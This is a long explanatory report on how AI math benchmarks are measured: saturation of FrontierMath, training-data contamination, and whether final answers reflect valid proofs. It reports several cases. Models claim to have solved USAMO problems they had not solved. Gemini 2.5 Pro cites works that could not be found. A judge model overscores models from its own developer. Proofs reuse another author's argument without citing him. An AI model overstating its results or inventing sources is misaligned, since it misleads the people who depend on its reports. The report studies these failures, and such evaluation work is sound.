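The jump in scores between early 2026 and June 2026 is mostly due to the corrected problems in version 2. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.6% on the old Tier 4 and, according to Digital Applied, 78.0% on the new one, where Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. About 38 of the 48 points between 39.6% and 88% therefore come from the new version of the test, and only 10 from the better model. Plotting both versions as a single line makes the improvement in mathematical ability look much larger than it was.

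Even scores on the same version aren't fully comparable. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per problem because more and more models were running out. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 10% dates from before that change. Gemini 3 Pro's 19% on Tier 4 counts three of the 48 problems as wrong because the connection to the model kept failing. If it had solved all three, it would have scored 25%.

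Still, such details are far too small to explain the overall trend. Scores on Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 98% in 14 months, and the old version's ceiling of about 62% probably hid some of the progress.

In September 2026, Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI meant that for every problem, at least one model had found the answer in at least one run. Astra still missed a problem in the run that OpenAI reported.

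Tier 4 wasn't yet saturated under Akhtar and colleagues' definition. OpenAI's table lists five models, with Astra first at 97.6% and Claude Opus 5 last at 73.2%. Treating them as the top five gives a saturation index of 0.18, which is low even with the reduced sample size. The tier could still separate the best model from the fifth best, but it had almost no room left to show that a later model was better than Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score later that month was only one problem higher.

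### Mastery, or a measurement that has run out?

If the best models all score near the ceiling of a valid test, they may simply have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues therefore call saturation neutral, and consider it a problem only when it hides the models' differences or weaknesses.

The most direct way to test whether a model has mastered a task is to write new questions of the same kind. If it has, it should score about as well on them as on the original ones. Yearly math contests come close to providing such questions. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the AIME and the HMMT of February 2026, which suggests that it had largely mastered short-answer contest problems, unless the problems from these contests were already in its training data.

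Examining the remaining errors also helps. The model has probably mastered the task if nearly all of them come from wrong answer keys or faulty grading. If many are real mistakes, the model still has weaknesses, even though its score has little room to rise. This was the case for elementary word problems in early 2025, when models still failed some of them after Vendrow and colleagues had removed the flawed questions.

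Another approach is to give the same models a test with more room at the top. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* compares three models on MATH-500 and on a task that requires short formal proofs in basic logic:

| Model | MATH-500 | Writing logic proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |

DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are half a point apart on MATH-500 and 45 points apart on the test that requires proofs in an unfamiliar notation. MATH-500 clearly did not show a large difference between them, but that difference may not be in the skill MATH-500 measures, since writing such a proof is a different task from finding a number. Separate scores for easier and harder problems would be better evidence, because the task would stay the same.

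How models solve Tier 4 problems also matters. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote the last one to be solved. He said that models had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own. This is some evidence of mastery, though it comes from a single problem.

With so few problems, even a perfect score of 41 out of 41 has a Wilson interval that extends down to 91%, so a model with that score could still fail nearly one in ten new problems of the same kind.

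Success on Tier 4 also didn't carry over to unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model gets $300 of computing and 72 hours for each, and must write a proof or disproof that a computer can check. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The format is part of the difficulty, since turning an 18-page proof of another Erdős problem into checkable code took 1.2 million lines. But mathematicians already know the result each Tier 4 problem requires, so a model can master the tier and still rarely solve an open problem.

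The new test didn't separate most of the models either. The other four that Epoch AI ran, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, all scored zero. With those four and Astra as the top five, the saturation index is 0.78. That is high on the paper's scale, even though Astra, the best model, failed 66 of the 68 problems.

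## Questions the model has already seen

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, where most math benchmarks are available. A benchmark is contaminated for a model if that model's training data contained the benchmark's questions or close copies of them. The model may then answer from memory, in which case its score will overstate how well it does on new questions.

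The size of the overstatement depends on how good the model is. Suppose it remembers the answers to a share c of the questions and gets a share a of the others right. Then

score = c + (1 − c)a

which is c(1 − a) more than it would score without the memory. If c is 20%, a model with a true accuracy of 50% scores 60%, while one with a true accuracy of 95% scores 96%. To get from 90% to 97%, a model would have to remember 70% of the answers, assuming the questions it remembers are no harder than the rest. If it remembered only questions that it would otherwise fail, 7% would be enough.

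### How the questions get into training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways benchmark questions can enter a model's training data. A program that collects web pages may copy the benchmark's own files, or it may pick up blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that discuss the questions. Question-and-answer collections used in later stages of training may include test questions. Finally, a developer may add the questions on purpose to raise the model's leaderboard rank.

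The usual defence is to delete any training text that shares long word sequences with a benchmark, but this catches only near-exact copies. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, describes a more thorough search, which found several MATH-500 problems in the training data in Chinese translation. Some also asked for a slightly different quantity, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, which would change an answer of 3/8 to 11. Such a problem shares almost no word sequences with the original but still teaches the answer. In other cases, the answer to a Humanity's Last Exam question appeared as an intermediate step in the solution to another problem. The developers removed everything they found but acknowledge that the search could miss some contamination.

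Benchmark questions can also reach a model through training problems written by other models. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that such synthetic data, paraphrases, and fragments of solutions can remain in the training data after a developer has deleted every original question.

A new exam can contain old questions. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the problems in AIME 2025 and found 8 of the 30 in a similar form, compared with one from that year's HMMT. One of the AIME problems reduces to finding the number bases b for which b + 7 divides 9b + 7, a question somebody had already asked on Quora. Most of the eight were easy, and Balunovic and colleagues concluded that they didn't affect the overall results.

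### Remembering an answer and practising a method

A model that has seen a question may have memorized its answer or learned how to solve problems of that kind. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) tested this by training small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on data that included varying numbers of copies of the MATH test. The contaminated models scored higher on the test, but changing only the wording or only the numbers in the problems eliminated their advantage at every level of contamination. The models had memorized answers and learned no mathematics that carried over to the altered problems. Larger models might learn more from the same text.

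Practising on similar problems is different from having seen the test questions, and is often legitimate. GSM8K includes 7,473 problems for training, and students prepare for the AIME with past papers. A model that solves more new AIME problems after practising on old ones has improved at AIME problems.

Practice weakens a score as evidence for a broader claim. A model that has practised thousands of contest problems may be no better at other mathematics, and it has an unfair advantage when its general ability is compared with that of a model that hasn't practised. If the training problems are the test questions with new numbers, a high score doesn't even show that the model can solve other problems of the same type.

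A developer can fit a model to a test without training on it, by making many versions and releasing the one that scores highest. Balunovic and colleagues count this as contamination too.

### GSM1k, a newly written twin

The most direct way to measure contamination is to write a second test just like the first and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from language models. The researchers dropped a problem if a second person got a different answer, then removed more so that the answers matched GSM8K's in size. This left 1,205 problems, which they called GSM1k.

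The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues checked this in three ways. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. People solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

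Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The drops were systematic in the Phi and Mistral families, but the strongest models of 2024, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems without having memorized them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

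Memorization explained only part of the drops. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen before, and the models that assigned higher probabilities to the GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops. But the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had seen a few GSM8K questions and showed hardly any drop. A version of Mistral trained with synthetic math data had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the questions a fairly low probability. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

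For a model that scores 95% on both tests, the difference between the scores has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so the comparison could miss a small effect from memorization. GSM1k may also have fewer flawed questions than GSM8K, because a second person had to agree with every answer. In that case, an uncontaminated model should score a little higher on GSM1k, and a model with equal scores could have gained a few points on GSM8K from memorization.

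A twin benchmark is also useful for only a limited time. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, after which new models could train on it too.

### Altered questions and the argument over GSM-Symbolic

Changing existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the variants than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Adding a clause that looked relevant but wasn't lowered scores by up to 65%. They concluded that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

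The statistical evidence for the first of these findings was weak. The original score comes from 100 questions, so a score of 95% has a Wilson interval from 89% to 98%. When *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested the 25 models one by one, three did significantly worse on the variants, one significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. That test ignored the link between each variant and its original, which makes real drops harder to detect. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, took the link into account and found a significant change for 8 of 20 models. At the usual threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result, so some of the changes were probably real.

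The drops in accuracy weren't necessarily due to memorization, because the variants also had larger numbers. In one template, the original question had 62 toys and the variants had between 100 and 500. The tutorial estimated that a small Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-mini, would do all the sums correctly 82.1% of the time with the larger numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is not far from the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no explanation other than patterns learned from training data.

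The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, and every model did significantly worse with them. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. But *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a blog post about a March 2026 rerun, argues that many such clauses aren't really irrelevant. Since the original clauses were never published, the rerun used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6, and the drop was about as large as before. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of them to be truly irrelevant, such as a remark that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls. One of the rejected clauses, that three of a basketball player's three-pointers had turned out to be two-pointers, might well lead a careful reader to correct the total.

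On the 117 questions, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped by 0 to 2 points, which wasn't statistically significant. With so few questions, the test could miss a real drop of a few points, but not one of 30 points. The GPT-4o version was from August 2024, so better training can't explain its smaller drop. Either most of the original drop came from ambiguous questions, or the clauses that passed the check were unusually easy to ignore.

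### When the method no longer works

A model that has memorized a problem's solution method can still solve the problem when only its numbers change. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore altered 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways. After the simple change, the original method still works. The hard change uses as few edits as possible to make that method fail. Both changes also give the problem a new answer, so a memorized answer would be wrong.

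| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath shows the effect of memorization. It solved 32.3% of the problems from MATH's training set but only 5.2% of those from the test set. After the simple change, it solved 7.3% of the training problems and 7.8% of the test problems, so its advantage on the training problems was gone. The two strongest models scored almost as well after the simple change, which suggests that their scores above 90% did not depend on remembered answers.

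The hard change is more difficult to interpret. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting next to each other. Of the 120 ways to choose three people, 10 put them in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered problem, the three give presentations in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then sit between the other two, which leaves 20 of the 720 ordered choices of three people, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

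Huang and colleagues estimated from a sample of 20 errors that such misapplied methods caused 40% of o1-mini's errors on these problems and 25% of Claude's. The other errors were ordinary, such as slips in calculation or missed cases. The altered problems are also harder, so most models would lose points on them even without contamination.

Later tests share this limitation. *RIDE* (2025) used a model to rewrite AIME 2024 problems, and scores fell by an average of 21.7% of their original value, which would lower a score of 80% to 63%. But the rewriting was designed to make the problems harder, so the drop is weak evidence that models had memorized the originals.

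*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 alterations to AIME 2024 and 2025, many of which scramble the text or encode it visually. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while freely downloadable models lost far more and sometimes scored zero. This is good evidence that the best models can cope with unfamiliar formats, but weaker evidence against contamination, because a model that recognises a problem can still give the answer from memory if the alteration leaves the answer unchanged.

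Frontier models still sometimes do worse when olympiad problems are altered. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples, but they don't show how common these failures are.

### Fresh competitions

The third approach is to test models on a contest that took place after their training. Balunovic and colleagues run MathArena this way. They usually test models within hours or days of a contest, and they mark any model released after the contest. The method takes little extra work because the organisers write new problems every year anyway.

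Balunovic and colleagues also tested older contests for contamination by comparing each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human results to adjust for any difference in difficulty. If contestants of a given rank scored three points higher in 2024, a model at the same level should too. Many models beat this expectation on AIME 2024 by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-32B-Preview, from the Chinese company Alibaba, beat it by about 40. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest that is less likely to be in training data.

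With 30 questions per paper, such gaps have a large margin of error. The two papers have different questions, so the comparison can't be paired, and a tester has to combine the standard errors of the two scores. The table gives the resulting 95% margin of error for a model that is equally good at both papers. The last column assumes that half the variance comes from randomness between attempts.

| True accuracy on both papers | Margin with one attempt, in points | Margin with four attempts, in points |
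|---|---|---|
| 50% | ± 25 | ± 20 |
| 80% | ± 20 | ± 16 |
| 95% | ± 11 | ± 9 |

A gap of 10 to 20 points for one model could therefore be chance, but QwQ's 40-point gap could not. Although many models had a gap in the same direction, these gaps aren't independent evidence, because the models all answered the same 60 questions. If the 2024 questions happened to suit language models, all the models would benefit.

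The human comparison doesn't fully solve this problem, because different problems are hard for models and for people. In the 2025 contests, models averaged 68.6% on number theory and 48.8% on combinatorics. If one contest had five more number theory problems and five fewer combinatorics problems than another, the average model would gain about 3 points, and contestants might gain nothing. That gain is too small to explain gaps of 10 to 20 points. Together with the smaller gaps on HMMT, this makes contamination of AIME 2024 likely for many models, but the amount for any one model is very uncertain.

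The comparison also works only for models that weren't trained on the newer paper. Training on both papers inflates both scores and shrinks the gap between them.

By 2026 the contests had become too easy for the best models, so Dekoninck and colleagues switched MathArena to questions from research mathematics. Its ArXivMath test takes questions from recent papers on arXiv, a website where mathematicians post their work, and replaces each set after three months. A language model drafts the questions and a person checks them. Each edition costs about $100 and takes a day's work. Models taking the test can run code but can't use the internet, where they could look up the paper.

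### Private tests and OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Benchmark makers can instead keep their questions secret, although private benchmarks haven't clearly lasted longer than public ones. According to *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark written by mathematicians, secrecy makes a test last longer but prevents outsiders from checking the questions or repeating the results. Outside readers might have found many of FrontierMath's faulty problems sooner if the problems had been public.

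Testing a company's model also exposes private questions, because researchers usually have to send them to the company's own computers. Zhang and colleagues thought companies were unlikely to train on the questions, but held back a few GSM1k problems in case they did.

Epoch AI has published 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, and OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of the others. Balunovic and colleagues criticise this kind of selective access because it gives one competitor an advantage. OpenAI could train on the problems, or it could use them to choose between versions of a model, which would be harder to detect.

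One check is to compare how OpenAI's models score on the problems the company can see and on the rest. On the old Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on the problems OpenAI had access to. But with only 48 problems, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 30 points for a model that solves about half, so this check would detect only blatant cheating.

The errors in the old version provide better evidence. A model that had memorized the answer key would have reproduced its wrong answers, then lost points when Epoch AI corrected them. GPT-5.5 Pro's score on the old lower tiers was below the maximum a model could get without matching any wrong answers, and its reported score rose by about 35 points after the corrections. OpenAI had published results for GPT-5.5 on the old version, so the model can't have trained on the corrected answers. This makes large-scale memorization very unlikely, but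 it doesn't rule out that OpenAI used the problems to choose between versions of the model.

Anthropic's results also suggest that a developer doesn't need special access to the problems to get a high score. Claude Fable 5 scored highest when the corrected version came out, although Anthropic had no such access.

### Can contamination explain the recent gains?

Memorization can't explain most of the gains, because scores have risen just as much on questions that the models could not have seen. OpenAI released both GPT-4o and o1 in 2024, before the 2025 AIME. GPT-4o scored 11.7% on that exam and o1 scored 81.7%. Eight of the problems had similar versions online, but even if o1 solved all eight from memory, it still solved 75% of the other 22.

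Research questions show the same trend. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that the best model's score on MathArena's current tests rose from a little under 20% for GPT-5 to 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol in about a year. They also found that a model's scores were almost always very consistent between question sets published before its release and those published after. A model that was remembering answers from the papers should do better on the earlier sets.

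That comparison isn't decisive. A model's training data usually ends some months before its release, so it may not have seen the most recent of the "before" papers either. An ArXivMath edition also has only about 40 questions, so comparing a single model's scores on two editions could easily fail to detect a 10-point difference. But the best model's score rose by about 60 points, far more than a 10-point effect could explain.

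Practice probably explains more of the gains than memorization does. Developers can train models on enormous numbers of contest problems, which also makes the models better at new ones. But o1-mini's score fell 16 points when the usual method stopped working, which suggests that this skill still had limits in 2025.

Contamination matters more when models' scores are close. On a 30-question AIME, one remembered answer adds up to 3.3 points, more than the usual gap between the best models. If one model scores 97% on an old exam and another scores 100%, the second may have scored higher only because it had seen one more of the questions.

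## Correct final answers and valid proofs

AIME, HMMT and FrontierMath give a point for the right number or expression, however the model arrived at it. Finding the answer often takes most of the work that a proof would. But a model can guess, extend a pattern from a few computed cases, or reach the right number through a faulty argument. Mathematicians accept a result only once somebody has proved it, so these tests leave out much of what mathematicians care about.

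### A right answer without a proof

Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for the best AIME students, asks for all positive whole numbers k such that

(C(n, 0)ᵏ + C(n, 1)ᵏ + … + C(n, n)ᵏ) / (n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive whole number n. Here C(n, i) is again the number of ways to choose i things from n. The easiest way to start is to try small cases:

| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
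|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 2 | 16/5 |
| k = 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| k = 3 | 1 | 10/3 | 14 | 346/5 |
| k = 4 | 1 | 6 | 41 | 362 |

Even values of k seem to work and odd ones don't, which is correct. In AIME format, the question might be how many values of k below 1,000 work. The answer is 499, and a model that extended the pattern without proving it would get full marks.

In the column for n = 2, the expression is (2ᵏ + 2)/3. When k is odd, 2ᵏ + 2 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3, so every odd k fails, which proves half the answer. For even k, the table shows only that the first few cases have no exceptions, and patterns like this can break. For example, joining points on a circle with straight lines makes at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but 31 for six.

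The proof for even k needs a new idea. Take a prime p that divides n + 1, let pᵉ be the highest power of p that divides n + 1, and write n + 1 = pN. C(n, i) is the product of the factors (n + 1 − j)/j for j from 1 to i. If p doesn't divide j, the factor is congruent to −1 modulo pᵉ. The remaining factors multiply to C(N − 1, i/p), with i/p rounded down. Raising C(n, i) to an even power removes any minus sign, so the whole sum is congruent modulo pᵉ to p times the corresponding sum for N − 1. By induction, N divides that smaller sum, so pᵉ divides the original one. This works for every prime that divides n + 1, so n + 1 divides the sum.

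### The 2025 US olympiad

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could write such proofs. They started within hours of the problems' release and eventually tested eleven models. Each model wrote four full solutions to each of the six USAMO problems. The four graders had all been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each solution out of seven points, giving partial credit for real progress.

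The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 averaged 9.1 and o4-mini averaged 8.0. The other seven models averaged 2.0 or less.

Several of these models had high final-answer scores. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.6% on AIME 2025 but 2% on the USAMO. Its successor, o4-mini, scored 99.5% on AIME 2025, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, but 19% on the USAMO.

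USAMO problems are much harder than AIME problems, which explains part of the gap. But problem 5 has an answer that is easy to guess, and no model averaged more than 0.3 out of 7 on it. QwQ, one of Alibaba's models, averaged zero. One of its attempts correctly derived that all even numbers work, but then gave 2 as the boxed answer on the assumption that the answer had to be a single number. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a boxed final answer.

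The most common errors were logical, such as unjustified steps. Models also called crucial steps trivial or assumed that a pattern from small cases would continue. In all four attempts at problem 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that Petrov and colleagues couldn't find. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have solved it.

### From 30% to a perfect score

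The gap between correct answers and valid proofs closed quickly. In July 2025, the models that Balunovic and colleagues tested on that year's IMO all scored below 40%. At the same olympiad, unreleased models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said its model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access.

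A year later, dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports this as the first perfect score by an AI model. Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved one, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). RedNote said that the IMO's organisers received its solutions for marking and that the rules banned human help. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported an unofficial score of 42 for each.

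Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* suggests why progress was so fast. In March 2025, its author thought that models like o3-mini already had much of what they needed to solve many of the USAMO problems, and that small improvements could get them there. On this view, the USAMO scores were low partly because models hadn't yet learned to turn their ideas into complete arguments.

### First Proof

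A talented teenager can solve olympiad problems in a few hours. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, instead uses research problems that its contributors have solved but not published. The first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading. AI models together solved at least six of the ten problems, according to Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. But some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes unclear how much people had helped.

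For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic "harnesses", programs that call publicly available models many times and combine the outputs. Each system had 24 hours for ten problems, with no human input.

One of the problems in First Proof is a variant of a question about how short a paper Möbius strip can be for its width. Richard Schwartz, who set the problem, had already published a proof that the length must be more than √3 times the width. The new version allows a different kind of map from the strip into space, but the limit is still √3. If a test had asked only for that number, a model could have copied it from the earlier paper. First Proof gave the number in the question and asked for a proof. Three systems found a proof, all by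 adapting Schwartz's earlier argument.

Thirty experts graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. Two or three experts assigned each solution to one of four categories: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejected. The first two categories counted as a pass, so a passing proof could still contain small errors.

The most difficult decisions were between minor and major revisions. The organisers told referees to choose minor revisions only if they were confident that an expert could fix the proof without anyone needing to check the correction. Two careful referees could easily disagree about this, because they were judging a correction nobody had made yet. An editorial board settled each case. Some answers were so close to the line that *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives scores as ranges, with six or seven problems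 for the best system, ProofCouncil, and four or five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil uses the same ChatGPT model but can also consult Claude and Gemini.

Referees often found that a solution covered the routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest one, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the result. Several solutions to the Möbius problem reused Schwartz's terminology and even his labels without citing him. One system solved a problem about random differential equations with a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made much progress on a problem in metric geometry.

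In the third round, in October 2026, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to First Proof (2026). Both totals were two higher than in June, which implies that the organisers had settled on scores of seven and five for that second round. A rise from seven to nine out of ten isn't statistically significant by itself (p = 0.58), and the problems were different. But this time every problem, including the hardest ones, was solved by at least one system. Astra's run cost $36 and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. The writing is still weaker than the mathematics, and only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

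### Problems that nobody had solved

AI models now also prove theorems that were open problems. In October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems from most of the main areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report full solutions for 63% and solutions of special cases for another 27%. They rate at least three as worthy of a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a computer search can sometimes find. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

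OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems, and it fully solved only around 6% of them. But mathematicians hadn't solved these problems, and the average cost was very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result.

If a model that proves new theorems misses 3% of the questions on a high-school contest, it makes sense to check the contest's answer key and grading program before concluding that the model can't do high-school math. Errors in the old version of FrontierMath made the best models look weaker than they were.

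### Three ways to check a proof

A proof has no answer key, so the grader is usually a human expert, a judge model with a marking scheme, or a proof checker.

Experts are the standard that others are measured against, but they don't always agree. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made 48 flawed solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems by inserting errors into correct proofs, and had two experts mark them from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. To summarise agreement in one number, Ospanov and colleagues use the quadratic weighted kappa:

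κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49

Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gave i points and the other gave j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often this would happen if their marks were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the difference in points is squared, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. Agreement between the two experts was 0.76.

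Experts can also miss errors, especially in long proofs outside their specialty, and they are slow and expensive. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that a main finding of the second round was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

Judge models are far cheaper, but in 2025 they were much too generous. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of good grading, then had them mark the USAMO proofs. These are some of the totals out of 42:

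| Model that wrote the proofs | Human graders | o3-mini as judge | Claude 3.7 as judge | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

As a judge, o3-mini ranked QwQ first among the eleven models, although human graders had ranked it near the bottom. o4-mini's marks were closer to the human ones, but it overscored the four models from OpenAI, its own developer, by an average of 8.5 points and the other seven by 2.8.

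Newer judges are better but still fall short of experts. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, none of the 14 models in Ospanov and colleagues' main comparison reached a kappa of 0.70, and without them the best reached only 0.53. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many per solution, or about 8 points over a six-problem olympiad. Its kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it had to argue for each possible mark and then rate the arguments repeatedly. The test has only 48 solutions to six problems. Its errors were planted and meant to be subtle, so judges may do better on ordinary proofs. Newer models may also be better judges than Gemini 3 Pro.

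A judge can also miss an error that it would recognise in another context. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* found that models often write proofs containing steps that they reject when shown them in isolation. Checking a proof one step at a time may therefore catch errors that grading it as a whole misses.

The third option is Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the theorem and the proof as code, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules. Neither fatigue nor confident writing can affect the result. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written in the code is true.

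The remaining risk is that the code states a different theorem from the intended one. This could easily happen with Problem 5 of the USAMO. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 10/3 is 3. A careless translation of "the expression is a whole number" would therefore be true for every k, including odd k, and Lean would accept a proof that all positive whole numbers work. The correct translation says that n + 1 divides the sum. Lean accepts both versions as valid statements, so a person has to compare the code with the original question.

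Somebody still has to check that a formal statement matches the original problem, though this is much less work than checking the whole proof. About 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Petrov and colleagues object that Lean can also reject an otherwise valid formal proof for a minor error, where a human grader would take off a point. And a proof that Lean accepts may still be unoriginal, unreadable or missing the citations that First Proof's referees looked for.

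### Are final answers still a fair proxy?

The case against final-answer scores was strongest in early 2025. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by a former IMO silver medallist, noted that o3-mini had solved 32% of FrontierMath in OpenAI's tests but couldn't, as far as its author knew, solve a single recent IMO problem. On Hungarian contest problems that required proofs, o3-mini did about as well as the country's best eighth-grader. The author had helped choose problems for contests with numerical answers and had found creative ones surprisingly hard to write. Problems with numerical answers tend to reward knowing a standard method and calculating accurately.

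Some of that mismatch came from the test settings. Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's lead mathematician, replied that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could, and that the model often corrected its mistakes in the extra time.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* argues more generally that grading only final answers inflates scores, because models sometimes get the right answer for the wrong reasons. Its main example is o4-mini, which was nearly perfect on AIME 2025 but consistently ranked in the bottom half of 24 models on formal logic proofs. But the two tasks are so different that the low proof scores don't show how often the model's AIME answers came from bad reasoning.

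High final-answer scores looked misleading in early 2025, but within 16 months models were writing perfect olympiad solutions. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, also proved seven of ten research results in First Proof. This progress is the best argument for using final answers as a guide to proof ability. They now seem to be a reasonable rough guide for the leading models, although they greatly overstated what the models of early 2025 could prove.

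The guide is less reliable for other models, and even good olympiad proofs don't guarantee success in research. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was one of the four models with an unofficial perfect score on the 2026 IMO. In First Proof's October round, a system built on Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 to run on the ten problems, and every solution it submitted contained major errors.

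## Measuring models that all score near the top

To rank several models that all score about 97%, a tester needs more evidence than those scores. This evidence can come from the models' results on other tests, the solutions they wrote, or new questions that most of them fail.

### What one answer is worth

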